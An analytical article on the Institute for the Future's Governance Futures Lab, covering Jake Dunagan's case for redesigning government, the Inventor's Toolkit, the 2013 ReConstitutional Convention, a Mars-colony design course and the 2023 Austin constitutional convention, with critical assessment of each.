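# The Institute for the Future's Governance Futures Lab and its experiments in redesigning government

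## Why the lab was founded and how its design method works

The Governance Futures Lab brings people together to practise political system design, which means devising a whole new system of government from stated values and assumptions instead of amending an existing one. The lab belongs to the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, California, that practises foresight, the systematic study of several possible futures as a guide to present decisions. According to the institute's press release *IFTF Hosts ReConstitutional Convention* (2013), the institute had by then practised foresight for 45 years, and the lab was a new initiative. Jake Dunagan, a political futurist, founded the lab and directs it.

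### From anthropology to the lab

Dunagan grew up outside Birmingham, Alabama, and took two degrees in visual anthropology before he had heard of futures studies. In the podcast interview *Futures of Democracy with Jake Dunagan*, he told Fisher how he discovered the field. As an undergraduate he helped start a bookshop. Professors left boxes of books on its doorstep, and one box contained an unpublished manuscript about redesigning the US Constitution on the basis of quantum physics. He returned to the manuscript after his master's degree, and it led him to Jim Dator, who taught futures studies at the University of Hawaii. In futures studies, Dunagan found anthropology's interest in whole cultures combined with the practical question of how to improve them.

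*Strategic Foresight Studio* (Dunagan, Draudt and colleagues, 2019) traces the lab's design method to a course Dator taught, which ran for more than 40 years. The course used an approach known as the Manoa School, after the university's campus. In this approach, students study governments but also train as "social inventors", people who design new institutions, and each must produce a political system.

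Dunagan took his doctorate in Hawaii and joined IFTF in 2008. He was the only formally trained futurist on its staff, according to the speaker's biography for Dunagan (2014), *Retooling Our Political System*. Three or four years later he proposed a laboratory for political system design. The global financial crisis had people discussing the failure of large systems, and IFTF was willing to experiment. Funding was harder to find because the idea fitted none of the funders' categories. Dunagan told Fisher that the lab has therefore always worked opportunistically, with mayors or on small grants.

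### The founding argument

Dunagan made the case for the lab in several places, including an article for the magazine GOOD and, a decade after the launch, *We Must Become Social Inventors*, an essay on a constitutional convention in Austin.

1. People who write a constitution build into it what their age believes about nature and human behaviour.
2. The framers of the US Constitution believed that the universe runs like a machine and that individuals use their reason to gain wealth and power.
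3. Science has since undermined those beliefs, and the conditions of government have changed too.
4. The failures of government are therefore structural, and electing better people will not cure them.

According to Dunagan, the framers saw the creator as an architect and engineer, considered Newton's physics the best available description of the creator's work, and set out to build political machinery on the same plan. They separated the branches of government to guard against human nature, because if everyone wants power, the design has to stop any small group from accumulating it.

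The framers' generation did talk this way. Epoch Times' *The ideas that formed the Constitution, Part 17* (2023), a newspaper essay on Newton's influence, gives several examples. John Dickinson told the Constitutional Convention in June 1787 that the states were planets and ought to move freely in their orbits. Charles Carroll of Carrollton compared the balance between federal and state governments to the attraction and repulsion that keep each planet at its station. But a shared vocabulary is weaker evidence than Dunagan needs. Dickinson was defending the states against delegates who wanted a dominant national government, and in the same speech he disputed James Madison's reading of the Roman tribunes, so he relied on history at least as much as astronomy. Speakers could use the solar system to support whatever they already believed, and some treated the analogy as a joke. When opponents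 of the Constitution in Massachusetts argued that nature itself recommends annual elections, James Bowdoin replied that the newly discovered planet Uranus takes eighty years to orbit the sun.

Evidence that people are also generous or confused would not make checks on power obsolete, because they are worth having even if only a few officeholders are greedy. Dunagan's own account of short-termism also depends on self-interest. In GOOD he traced most of government's failings to the assumption that humans are rational, together with built-in biases towards mechanical processes and short-term thinking. He then explained the short-term thinking by saying that politicians who face election every two, four or six years must show quick gains to their constituents, since "The future doesn't vote." In this explanation, politicians are rational people responding to incentives, much as the framers might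 have described them.

The Institute for the Future listed some of the ways conditions have changed since 1787: news then travelled by ship over months, and nobody could have planned for open data or for platforms that gather the opinions of millions. Yet in the same notice, the institute credits the old system with sustaining the country through the Industrial Revolution, which was also a period of change. Americans have also amended the Constitution 27 times, including to abolish slavery and give women the vote. Changed conditions show that a constitution needs examining, but they don't settle whether it has failed. Lum (2016), in *A futures perspective on constitutional governance*, agrees with Dunagan, arguing that constitutional government still rests on 17th- and 18th-century concepts and has hardly changed while citizens and their technologies have.

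The conclusion about structure has better support than the steps that lead to it. *Framed* (Levinson, 2012), a constitutional scholar's book on the federal constitution and those of the fifty states, opens with Minnesota, where the state government shut down for three weeks because its divided leadership could not agree on a budget. The shutdown shows that rules requiring rival parties to agree can produce a deadlock. Neither this argument nor Dunagan's point about election cycles depends on whether Newton's view of the cosmos influenced the framers.

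Neither quite shows that replacing officeholders is useless, though. An election that gave one party control of both branches would also have ended Minnesota's deadlock. Not all failures are constitutional, either. In the Institute for the Future's *On the Failures of Government*, a report of talks at the lab's first convention, a city attorney from Oakland describes staff who had lost a month of working days a year since 2008 while requests from citizens rose by a quarter. A larger budget would ease that strain under the existing charter. And when Dunagan listed for Fisher the incentives that discourage long-term planning, he included companies' quarterly reports as well as the election calendar. If firms also struggle to plan for the long term, an 18th-century constitution cannot be the whole cause.

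A structural fault also doesn't necessarily justify starting again from nothing, since a new rule may be enough to fix it. Dunagan responded in GOOD that people with better designs should have them ready for a crisis. He drew on Naomi Klein's *The Shock Doctrine*, which describes politicians pushing through ready-made policies after one. Dator argued similarly in the Journal of Futures Studies after the 2016 US election. He thought the new administration might destroy so much of the old order that designers would have an opportunity unequalled since 1789, and in his title he regretted the "Lack of Plausible Visions" for using it. By this reasoning, the lab is useful even if the present constitution is merely fragile, because it adds to the available alternatives.

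### The argument about political pace

Dunagan's second complaint was about speed. He made it in Institute for the Future's *Governance Futures Lab*, his blog post on why the lab should launch at that moment. He borrowed political theorist Sheldon Wolin's idea that politics moves more slowly than the economy and culture around it. Firms profit by replacing things, whereas legislators negotiate slowly and tend to preserve the institutions they sit in.

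His example was two copyright bills in the US Congress, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Protect IP Act (PIPA). Many people thought they were certain to pass. Then protests by internet users culminated in a blackout of websites on 18 January 2012, and the bills' prospects collapsed almost overnight.

Dunagan wanted institutions that match their pace to the matter at hand, from the geological time of a changing planet to the speed of an electronic signal. He did not conclude that government should move at the speed of the internet, since hurried decision-making, he wrote, also produced the PATRIOT Act, the security law that Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of September 2001. He had just returned from a conference in Austin where the political scientist James Fishkin argued that well-designed deliberation can greatly improve collective decisions, and Dunagan accepted that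 slowness can be a virtue.

The concession is sensible, but it somewhat weakens the founding argument. Congress passed one bill in weeks and abandoned two others in days under the same Constitution, so constitutional structure alone does not determine the pace of politics. Dunagan also gave no rule for telling which decisions should be slow and which should be fast, and a designer would need that rule most.

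### Quantum politics

The manuscript from the bookshop became *Quantum politics* (Becker, 1991), a collection of essays by political scientists and others, including one by the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe on what lawyers can learn from modern physics. Dunagan wrote in GOOD that the idea began in the early 1980s as a thought experiment by a group of political scientists and students at the University of Hawaii. If the framers built a government on Newton's physics, they asked, what would a government based on quantum physics look like?

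In Newton's mechanics, the present state of a system determines its future, and an observer can in principle watch the system without disturbing it. In quantum mechanics, the theory gives probabilities for many outcomes, and measuring a system affects it. Applied to politics, the quantum view suggested institutions that expect surprise and treat people as connected to one another rather than as separate units.

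Ingemar Nordin, a reviewer at Linköping University in Sweden, thought the exercise unsound. In his review, *Quantum Politics* (Nordin, 2009), which a blog republished, he argued that the book's contributors had misjudged how the two theories differ. Newton's physics already has relational properties, such as velocity, and it connects every material body with every other through gravity, so it is just as "holistic" as quantum theory. Quantum theory, for its part, makes very precise statistical predictions. And nobody needs atomic physics to notice that chance plays a part in society. Nordin's main objection was that a revolution in physics has no implications for what people should do in politics. Most of the contributors explicitly disclaimed any such implication, so he wondered why it mattered that Newton's theory was old. He was content to let social scientists take inspiration from physics,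 as they might from watching a fire.

This objection also applies to the lab's founding argument, since Dunagan too reasons from outdated physics to outdated government. He has conceded part of it. He told Fisher that quantum politics was "great at analyzing the failures of mechanistic thinking" but extremely difficult to turn into a working political system, and that very little of what came out was even novel. He mentioned sortition, the selection of officeholders by lot, as one of the few interesting results, but ancient Athens filled offices that way more than two thousand years before quantum physics.

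### The Inventor's Toolkit

Like quantum politics, the lab's method has a designer state a view of reality before proposing any institution, but it does not prescribe the view. IFTF published the Inventor's Toolkit in 2013 as a deck of cards that leads a user through the process. The toolkit's page, Institute for the Future's *Governance for the Future*, lists four steps: investigate, re-think, design and prototype. Dunagan and colleagues describe each step.

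**Investigate.** The user gathers the main complaints about government and the challenges it faces. When Dunagan runs the exercise with a group, he first asks what is wrong with government, and the group makes a shared list of defects. He finds that people do this easily and struggle only when they have to think of remedies for a whole system.

In the **Re-think** step, the user writes down the assumptions on which the later steps depend. These include the values the system should serve, a cosmology (what reality is like), a description of human nature, and the political subject (who or what counts as a member of the political community). The user may also set the territory. In one version, Dunagan asks each participant for three adjectives that describe human nature.

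In the design stage, the user works out a system that embodies the premises and could function, at least in theory. According to the Institute for the Future, a design has to settle how to manage resources, who has a voice, and how people make decisions together. The finished design describes institutions and their powers, often as a constitution.

**Prototype.** The user makes something that shows the design at work, such as a document, an object or software. The lab's own prototypes included App4Gov, a free online tool that elected officials could use to hand particular decisions to their constituents. IFTF tells users to keep testing and revising after this step.

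As an invented example, suppose a designer's complaint is that a city council keeps approving projects whose costs fall due after the next election. The designer assumes that people care about their descendants but attend mostly to what is in front of them, and chooses fairness between generations as a value. The political subject then includes residents not yet born. The designer therefore proposes a second chamber of 50 residents, drawn by lot for a single two-year term, with the power to delay for one year any decision that will cost the city money for more than 20 years. Members don't face re-election, and their only task is to consider the long-term costs that others overlook. The prototype might be a letter summoning a resident to serve and a staged hearing on a new stadium.

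The example also shows that an assumption constrains a design only loosely. A different user could start from the same view of human nature and propose a commission of experts or a legal limit on debt. The proposal also relies on an assumption the designer never stated, that residents drawn by lot will attend to the distant future once that is their job. The method's chief merit is probably that stating premises makes such gaps easier for critics to find, though they still have to look for them.

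The toolkit rewards consistency. When Dunagan used it in a 2015 course on governing Mars, he asked outside judges whether each design expressed its assumptions clearly and embodied them, whether it was original, and whether they thought it would work. Dunagan and colleagues write that no assumption counted as right or wrong, provided the student had reasoned it out well. This is in tension with the lab's founding argument, which faults the framers for building on beliefs that turned out to be false. A user of the toolkit could do the same and still score highly for coherence.

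### Hawaii 2050 and experiential futures

Dunagan's interest in staging possible futures grew largely out of a project he worked on in Hawaii before the lab existed. Around 1970 the state had held a public exercise called Hawaii 2000, with workshops across the islands and daily articles in the main newspaper. Dunagan considers it one of the most participatory futures projects ever. But he told Fisher that by 2000, residents were living in some of the futures they had least wanted, on overcrowded islands that relied on imports, tourism and the military.

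Dunagan, Dator and Stuart Candy, another futurist at the university, wanted to know why such a thorough exercise had made so little difference. They guessed that people had understood the possibilities but not felt them. For a successor project, Hawaii 2050, they staged four versions of the islands' future for about 600 people. The versions followed Dator's standard scheme of continued growth, collapse, a disciplined society living within limits, and transformation by high technology. Participants then discussed what they liked and disliked in each, and what they could do to bring it about or prevent it.

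This was an early case of what Dunagan and Candy call experiential futures, the staging of a possible future so that people can walk through and react to it. Candy devised a framework for planning such work, the Experiential Futures Ladder, and developed it further with Dunagan. According to Dunagan and colleagues, the designer works down from a setting (the future of Phoenix, Arizona) to a scenario (a Phoenix short of water). Next comes a situation that an audience can enter, such as a performance, and finally the "stuff", the props and costumes it needs.

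In 2007 Dunagan and his colleagues used an arts grant to stage scenes from a post-pandemic world, unannounced, in Honolulu's Chinatown. The project led to an interactive outbreak game in which players had to consider who should be vaccinated first. Swine flu arrived in 2009, the same week they meant to launch the game, and they rebuilt it to give out practical information.

The organisers of Hawaii 2050 had planned to take smaller versions of the event to the other islands, but officials refused. Dunagan says the officials instead held meetings in school gymnasiums, where people called out definitions of sustainability and somebody wrote them on a whiteboard. He suspects that the energy of the first event frightened a risk-averse government, though he allows that the officials may have had other reasons. A later project, Hawaii 2060, took place after he had left, and he believes it helped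 bring in a policy of considering future generations when the state makes new laws. He called the policy "a little bit symbolic".

Dunagan says staging should work because people cannot make decisions without emotion. This may be true, but he offered Fisher no comparison between people who walked through the four Hawaiis and people who only read about them. He counts a project as a success only if something changes afterwards. He added that the data to show such a change are often missing, because a decision may come years later, from people who have forgotten what prompted it.

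## The 2013 forecasting game and ReConstitutional Convention

### Connected Citizens

Three months before its first convention, the lab used an online forecasting game, Connected Citizens, to collect ideas from anyone with an internet connection. The game opened at noon Pacific time on 22 January 2013 and ran for about a day. The lab asked players to imagine hundreds of civic innovations that could improve their communities between 2013 and 2023. Public budgets were being cut, and before the game the Institute for the Future asked how citizens might fill the gaps in a shrinking public sector, and whether handing vital services to self-organised groups would leave some communities behind.

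Dunagan explained the rules in GovFresh's interview *Gaming the future of government* (2013). Players watched a scenario video, then posted "cards" of up to 140 characters. Others replied with their own cards, so one idea could grow into a thread of dozens. Players earned points according to the number of responses, and the game's guides gave special awards. The goal was to generate as many forecasts, ideas and comments as possible. IFTF had built the platform, the Foresight Engine, for games of this type. Players in another such game, documented in Institute for the Future's *Catalysts for Change*, rose through seven levels from Inspired to Legend.

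According to the Institute for the Future's *More than 6,700 microforecasts about the future of governance!*, 516 players posted 6,762 cards in 26 hours, or about 13 per player and more than four a minute. The top five players included an engineer in Seattle, students in Houston and Christchurch, and two people in Dubai. *Connected Citizens*, the institute's page for the game, lists 56 countries and describes the 516 as registered players. If some never posted, the active players averaged more than 13 cards. The average also doesn't show how evenly people took part.

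The total number of cards is a poor guide to the quality of the ideas, because replies counted as cards, so a joke, an objection and the tenth version of the same suggestion all raised it. The game also awarded points for responses, which rewarded provocative cards whether or not their ideas would work. The 140-character limit left little room to explain what a proposal would cost or who had the legal power to carry it out. IFTF's *Finding New Ideas for Governance from the Crowd* records that anyone could download the cards. Dunagan invited others to analyse them. The ten years the game asked about have passed, but IFTF does not appear to have published a check of which innovations arrived.

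Dunagan saw the game's limits clearly because he went straight from it to the Austin conference where Fishkin defended deliberation. Sanford Levinson, the constitutional scholar who wrote *Framed*, convened the conference, "Is America Governable?", at the University of Texas. The university's law school listed mostly professors of law and political science as participants, along with a former Republican congressman and the New York Times's Supreme Court correspondent. Dunagan estimated that he was younger than 95% of the audience.

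Dunagan thought the game and the conference were each incomplete without the other. In his post for the Institute for the Future, he called the game's question "relatively mundane" and its platform innovative. Anyone could join, and players could see at once how others responded. The conference took up a radical question with almost no technology beyond a few microphones. Participants needed deep knowledge of American law and history, and few people could attend, but those who did could talk at length with leading scholars.

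Dunagan's comparison can't show which format produces better ideas, because the two events differed in their questions and participants as well as their technology. A fairer test would have given both groups the same question and had independent judges rate the answers without knowing which group they came from. Dunagan used the comparison to plan the lab's next event, where he wanted to combine fast and slow ways of taking part.

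### The convention of April 2013

The ReConstitutional Convention took place on 26 and 27 April 2013. The lab was already working with the city of Palo Alto. In December 2012, about 70 people had come to IFTF's offices for the city's first "CivicMeet", where Dunagan and his colleagues led small groups on subjects such as affordable housing and the use of city data. The Institute for the Future's *CivicMeet Palo Alto* dates the meeting to December 2013, but this is evidently a mistake, because it mentions the April convention as still to come.

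In its advance notice, the Institute for the Future compared the event to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 and its 55 delegates. It promised more than 50 experts in social and political change, among them Levinson's fellow speaker from Austin, James Fishkin, and the game designer Jane McGonigal. They were to work through the four steps of the Inventor's Toolkit. The institute also pointed to changes in government already under way in Iceland, which was trying to crowdsource a constitution, and in Michigan, where emergency managers were running Detroit and six other cities.

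On the Friday evening, the experts were to present their work in Palo Alto's council chambers and take questions from the public. The mayor, Gregory Scharff, and IFTF's executive director, Marina Gorbis, were to host the panel. A design workshop was planned for Saturday. Institute for the Future's *Social Inventors Wanted!* invited artists, engineers, coders and others to join in Palo Alto or at a satellite site, where groups would turn design briefs into new systems or representations of those systems.

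IFTF's notices give different numbers of satellite sites. The advance notice lists nine: Birmingham (Alabama), Chicago, Honolulu, London, Los Angeles, New York, Singapore, Washington and Yangon. The workshop invitation mentions ten but lists only eight, leaving out Yangon, although it refers elsewhere to Burma. *Gov Futures Lab hosts ReConCon*, which IFTF wrote after the event, also gives ten. A decade later, IFTF again gave nine. None of these notices names a tenth site, so nine is the safer figure. The count of ten may include Palo Alto.

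The comparison with Philadelphia makes the lab's event seem more substantial than it was. The delegates of 1787 had credentials from their states and worked for almost four months, whereas the lab chose its experts, added volunteers and gave them two days. The lab also treated the failure of present institutions as a given in its invitation, which probably attracted people who already agreed. Fishkin, best known for Deliberative Polling, was well placed to suggest an alternative. In that method, researchers question a scientific sample of the public before and after it discusses an issue. The lab's convention had no such sample, so its proposals could not show what a wider public would support after deliberation.

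### The speakers' diagnoses and proposals

Two sessions of talks introduced the subject. Eleven speakers discussed the challenges that governments will face, and the Institute for the Future's *On the Challenges of Government* finds two themes in their talks: boundaries are blurring, and people depend on one another more. Benjamin Bratton, a theorist of technology, described states that turn into cloud platforms and platforms that begin to act as states. The futurist Jamais Cascio warned that desperation over the climate could make planetary geoengineering attractive to some groups. Chris McKay and Jim Keravala discussed space colonies, where people design the air supply and everyone's survival depends on everyone else. Rachel Maguire wanted a system of "public dying" to accompany public health, because end-of-life care costs patients and society so much. The range was impressive, but the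 speakers mostly raised problems for designers to solve and proposed institutions for few of them.

The second session, on the failures of government, was closer to the lab's founding complaint. Levinson called the present American system "at least inefficacious and at worst imbecilic". He had proposed a new constitutional convention in a 2006 book. In *Constitutional Convention 2.0*, Levinson (2024) recalled that few readers disputed his account of the Constitution's undemocratic features, but most seemed satisfied enough with what the government did and cared little about how it reached its decisions. This is a difficulty for the lab too, because people who are persuaded that the government's structure is flawed may not care until they dislike the results.

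City attorney Kiran Jain described Oakland's staff as overstretched. They had lost a month's work each year while requests had risen by a quarter, leaving about 27% less time for each request. The Institute for the Future reported that this was forcing officials to rethink how they delivered services. Experiments were under way to involve residents in budgeting and to fund small local businesses directly.

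Micah Sifry, a writer on technology and politics, offered the most concrete proposals. He wanted four changes to voting:

- a binding "none of the above" option on the ballot
- "bipolar" voting, which lets a voter vote against a candidate instead of for one
- an open exit poll, in which voters attach comments to their votes for later analysis
- a deregulated ballot that gives options outside the two main parties a fair chance

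Under the first proposal, an election is void unless some candidate gets more votes than "none of the above". Suppose 1,000 people vote, and candidate A gets 340 votes, candidate B gets 300 and "none" gets 360. Neither candidate has beaten "none", so officials call a new election. If the parties then nominate C and D, and C gets 450 votes, D 350 and "none" 200, C takes office. The threat of a rerun gives parties a reason to avoid nominating unpopular candidates.

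The result in this example depends on "none" being binding. In Nevada, where "none" is on the ballot but can never win, A would have taken office with 340 votes. IVN's *Would You Vote for 'None of the Above'?* reports that opponents of the Nevada law objected that a vote for "none" has no legal meaning. A law proposed in New Hampshire would have called a special election if "none" won a majority. It doesn't in the example, so A would have won under that rule too.

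A drawback of Sifry's version is that 360 voters can cancel an election in which 640 people chose a candidate. His plan to open up the ballot would make this more likely. If five candidates get 170, 165, 165, 160 and 160 votes, 180 votes for "none" void the result, and 18% of voters overrule the other 82%. IFTF's summary of the proposal leaves open who holds the office in the meantime and whether rejected candidates may stand again. Without a rule against it, the same candidates could return and lose to "none" repeatedly.

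If officials subtract the votes against a candidate from the votes for that candidate, a vote against A in a two-person race has the same effect on the margin as a vote for B. Bipolar voting then lets voters express themselves more accurately but gives them no new power over the result. With three candidates, the same method can change the winner, sometimes oddly. If A has 100 votes for and 400 against, B has 100 for and 390 against, and C has 10 for and none against, C wins with the support of 1% of the voters.

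Officials could learn from an open exit poll why people voted as they did, which vote totals don't show. But the poll would have to strictly protect the secret ballot, because a vote buyer or an employer could use a distinctive comment attached to a vote to confirm how someone had voted.

All four proposals would repair the existing system, and Nevada's law shows that a state can regulate a "none" option by ordinary legislation. Dunagan told Fisher that the convention's method was meant to go deeper than asking how to "tweak the voting system", but Sifry's tweaks are the convention's most precisely recorded ideas. They are also much easier to try than a new constitution, because a single city could test one and compare the result with earlier elections.

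Other speakers were interested in public participation. Stephen Duncombe, who studies activism, saw the Occupy Wall Street protests as a sign of both disappointment with government and the will to act on its failures. Stuart Candy called for a "structure of participation" that would let the public imagine futures together. Andrea Schneider wanted the public and government to collaborate on changes anchored inside the system, and she doubted that software would be enough: "there is no app for substantive systems change."

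### App4Gov

The lab also demonstrated App4Gov, its planned open-source tool for handing officials' decisions to constituents, at the same convention. Institute for the Future's *App4Gov* describes a platform where users would vote on every decision a politician makes, and the politician would see their comments and questions in real time. The institute imagined it in use everywhere from student councils to the Senate. David Evan Harris and Bettina Warburg-Johnson presented App4Gov as an idea rather than a working service, since IFTF wrote only that the lab "wants to build" the platform.

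*Open Source Government?*, Harris's chapter for a book on social innovation, sets out the reasoning. It borrows the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that American politicians depend on campaign donors and shape their decisions accordingly. Candidates spent more than $7 billion on the 2012 elections. An official who had to follow constituents' votes would have nothing to sell to donors, and every decision would be open to inspection. Harris and his colleagues considered running the app itself as a candidate for one of California's seats in the US Senate.

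Schneider's objection has some force here. A senator who obeyed App4Gov would still have one vote in a hundred, and party leaders and committees would still decide which bills reached the floor. Donors could spend their money persuading the app's users instead of the senator. Low turnout would also be a problem. If 5,000 people in a district of 500,000 voters voted on a water rights bill, 2,501 of them could bind the representative, and they might well be the ones with the most money at stake. Few people have time to study every decision a legislator makes, which is a major reason for electing legislators.

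Harris partly answered this by describing App4Gov as a thought experiment, a piece of performance art and a "deliberate provocation" to politicians who spend their time raising money. He also thought that public policy could hardly serve the public unless the logic behind officials' decisions changed fundamentally, which is close to Schneider's view. The app works as a provocation even if it never runs, but as a proposal for government it would need rules on turnout, on who sets the agenda and on what happens when constituents vote for incompatible things, such as lower taxes and higher spending.

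### What became of the designs

The surviving record documents the event better than the designs it produced. After the convention, IFTF promised to publish the results on a dedicated website, and an update to the workshop invitation announced that the teams' prototypes were on display there. The passage from that site preserved on a wiki is IFTF's mission statement for the lab and describes no designs. App4Gov is the best-documented prototype from the weekend, but it was the lab's own project, and IFTF had announced it before the teams met. Nobody can therefore judge from the public record whether two days with the toolkit produced workable systems of government, or how the groups in Yangon and Birmingham differed in what they wanted.

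Press coverage does not fill the gap. Much of it concerned the January game, and some came from people close to the lab. Boing Boing's *Play a forecasting game about the future of civic engagement* (2013) was a notice by one of Dunagan's colleagues at IFTF. P2P Foundation's *Connected Citizens* reproduces an Open University catalogue entry based largely on the game's own description.

That spring, a writer at service-science.info agreed with the organisers that new rules matter as much as new technology, but thought them much harder to invent. An engineer can picture a starting point and a useful end state, such as machines that waste almost no energy. For rules, people have to settle who belongs to the population, which members have rights, and what would count as moral improvement. The writer was "not sure ReConCon is there yet". The toolkit does make designers answer the first two questions,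 but it lets them choose the answers by assumption, so it mostly exposes the difficulty rather than removing it.

The lab returned to the convention in October 2023, when Dunagan hosted an online session for participants to discuss how it had influenced them over the following decade. There appears to be no record of what they said. In the invitation, the Institute for the Future declared that the breakdown of systems forecast in 2013 had arrived. The original forecast had no date or measure attached, so it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong.

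Dunagan described the convention to Fisher as a "test run" that was "really successful in the room" and produced many great ideas, and he said the lab had pushed the work forward since. He named no government that had adopted or tested any of those ideas, and no such government appears in IFTF's accounts of the event. Dunagan's own test of success is that something must change afterwards, and the convention has not been shown to meet it. Its clearest legacy is the method, which he used again, in modified form, at the Austin convention of 2023.

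## Later uses of the toolkit: a Mars colony in 2015 and a US constitution in 2023

### Six governments for Mars

The fullest record of anyone using the Inventor's Toolkit comes from a studio course that Dunagan taught in the autumn of 2015 at the California College of the Arts, in a new MBA programme in strategic foresight. His six students designed governments for a human settlement on Mars in 2050, and all six later wrote the account of the course with him. Dator's course in Hawaii had also used Mars. Because Mars has no institutions, designers start with something close to a blank slate, which makes it harder for them to fall back on the system they know.

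The students first worked in pairs on scenarios for the settlement, and each pair used a different technique. One pair used Dator's four futures. Leticia Murray and Gregory Stock drew a grid with one axis running from anarchy to a reign of terror and the other from uniformity to diversity, and wrote a scenario for each quadrant. Julia Rose West and Ryan Hogan used causal layered analysis, which looks for the assumptions and metaphors beneath an issue. They asked why anyone would move to Mars, and came up with scientific exploration, religious freedom, a search for enlightenment and an escape pod for a chosen few.

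Each student then worked through the toolkit alone. Alida Draudt planned for 50,000 residents, both humans and artificial intelligences. She drew on nomadic life and the size of groups people naturally form to design an anarchist system she called the Mars Anarchy. West began with her values and gave children a part in governing, so that the colony would design its future with them instead of for them. Stock imagined Mars as a commons, using ideas from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources.

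Dunagan and colleagues describe each of these systems in only a few lines. They don't specify how Draudt's anarchists would settle a dispute over the air supply, or how old a child must be to have a say in West's colony.

### The judges' scores

Two outside judges scored the designs. One was a designer and futurist, and the other was a NASA scientist who worked on the ethics of colonising space. They rated each design from 1 to 5 on clarity of assumptions, consistency with those assumptions, workability, originality and overall quality, for a total of 5 to 25.

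| Student | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| 3 | 17 | 15 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| 6 | 22 | 16 | 38 |

Each judge's favourite was the other's lowest-rated design. Judge 1 gave student 5 the lowest total the rules allow, while Judge 2 gave the same student their highest score. The correlation between the judges' scores is about −0.71, on a scale from 1, where the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, to −1, where one rises exactly as the other falls.

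The judges appear to have opposite ideas of good government mostly because of student 5's design. Without it, the correlation is about −0.15, which is close to no relationship. The sample is also very small. With six designs, even unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as the one for all six about one time in ten. The safest reading is that the judges did not agree.

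The two judges also used the scale differently. Judge 1's totals span 18 points and Judge 2's only five, so Judge 1's scores largely determine the order when the two are added together. The top two designs are then only one point apart. The course needed one winner for its final stage, and West's design won. Dunagan also critiqued the designs, but he and his co-authors don't explain how the judges' scores and his opinion produced that result.

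Draudt recalled that some judges loved her design and others despised it, and she came to value the debate that a divisive design provokes. Student 5's scores fit her description, although the table identifies students only by number.

The published scores are totals, so they don't show which criteria the judges disagreed on. The judges might reasonably have differed over whether an untried system would work. It should have been easier to agree on whether a student had stated her assumptions clearly, yet Judge 1 gave student 5 a total of 5, which means the minimum on every criterion, including that one. Judge 1 may have disliked the whole design and marked everything down. Dunagan and colleagues accept that the scoring was "highly variable and subjective".

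The scores show that this procedure could not reliably identify a best design. They don't show that the designs were poor, since a third judge might have agreed with either of the first two. They also aren't evidence that the toolkit improved the designs, because nobody in the course attempted the task without it.

### Staging success and failure

For the last step, Dunagan divided the class into two teams of three. Each had an hour to stage life under West's system, one team showing it thriving and the other showing it in collapse.

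West, Hogan and JJ Hadley staged the thriving version. They covered the lights with red vellum, gave visitors lab coats and name tags, and treated them as newly appointed innovators arriving for orientation. The visitors ate chalky food bars, drank cloudy water and took part in a ritual with red sand. Dunagan found the room clinical and "somewhat foreboding", although it represented a successful society.

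The other team looked for a weak point in a government that relies on children, and chose child labour. They built a museum set in 2060, where guides led visitors past relics of a revolt that had broken the colony apart ten years earlier. The visitors then played the last survivors of the "Martian Collective" and discussed what had gone wrong.

The published account doesn't explain how child labour leads to revolt, but it is easy to see how child labour could arise. Treating children as partners in public work removes one of the usual reasons for keeping them out of other work, and a settlement short of workers would be tempted to use them. West could have responded with a minimum working age or inspectors from outside the colony.

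This was probably a more useful way to examine a design than the scoring. The failure team identified a specific loophole that a designer could try to close, whereas a designer can't tell from a total of 14 or 19 what to repair. But Dunagan had assigned the outcomes beforehand, so neither scene is evidence of how West's government would probably turn out.

The students believed that the toolkit made the task possible. West wrote that without it nobody could have devised intelligible designs in the time, and Murray doubted that the class would have imagined six distinct systems. They wrote these reflections nine months after the course, in an article with their former teacher, and had already had a year of graduate study when they took the course. Their testimony is good evidence that the toolkit helps trained people organise a large task quickly, but much weaker evidence about the quality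 of the results.

For people without such training, the toolkit may work mainly as an introduction to the subject. Lindsea Wilbur took it on a train journey across the United States in 2013. In the Institute for the Future's *Not a Form but a Philosophy of Our Time*, Wilbur describes a bartender in Omaha who was puzzled by the word "governance" but answered "community" at once when Wilbur asked what mattered most in her life.

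Designing a whole government alone taught Hogan that complex systems are hard to change, and that some established systems have lasted partly because of their merits. This fits poorly with the lab's case for starting afresh, though he still thought such systems badly needed innovation. After the course, he also no longer believed that better technology would solve most problems.

### The Austin convention

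In October 2023, Dunagan used a modified version of the toolkit on the US Constitution at the Austin Constitutional Convention. The project began with the question "what if women designed the next constitution?" Dunagan and his co-organisers, Ilana Lipsett and Pam Ryan, took comments from scholars, activists and journalists, and widened the idea into a pilot to show what a more inclusive design process might produce. The Tingari-Silverton Foundation funded the convention.

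Ten people took part. According to the Institute for the Future, the organisers invited them for their knowledge and experience, and for how their experiences would complement or contrast with one another. They differed in region, gender, age and ethnicity, and included activists, scholars, students, film-makers and lawyers. The organisers say they favoured no ideology beyond a basic commitment to democracy and care for future generations.

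In the opening discussion of government's defects, participants complained that patriarchy and nationalism help some people consolidate power and exclude others. They also complained that government is "designed to frustrate", meaning that it works badly on purpose because officials would have less freedom if it worked well.

Participants then named the values they wanted a constitution to put into practice. The published list has 26, among them accountability, dignity, mutual aid, joy, ancestral wisdom and "weird". Only justice and empathy appear twice. Participants described human nature with words such as curious, compassionate, traumatised, tribal and easily distracted. Their descriptions of reality included "chaos with purpose" and "what we pay attention to".

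Dunagan was struck by how many of the answers concerned relationships between people, and contrasted them with the framers' view of people as self-interested. The contrast holds only in part, because the list of adjectives also includes "individualistic" and "opportunistic", which the framers would have recognised.

Some answers would also make governing difficult. If reality is in the eye of the beholder, as one participant wrote, a court has no obvious way to decide which of two witnesses to believe. Another participant thought that reality "needs to be more objective". Dunagan admits that a slippery reality makes a constitution harder to design.

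A list of values leaves the same kind of difficulty unresolved. The participants wanted stability and "amendable systems", unity and pluralism, ancestral wisdom and a forward-looking government. An amendment to the Constitution must be ratified by 38 of the 50 states, so any 13 can block one. Lowering the requirement to 30 states would raise the number needed to block an amendment to 21, making the constitution easier to change but less stable. People who want both stability and amendable systems could still disagree about how many states to require.

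Before writing their own preambles, the group looked at dozens from other national constitutions, many of which followed wars or other disasters. Dunagan thinks of a preamble as a mission statement for the society that a constitution will create. Each participant wrote one separately to express their own values and assumptions. This let everyone speak, but it also meant that nobody had to compromise on the wording of a shared text.

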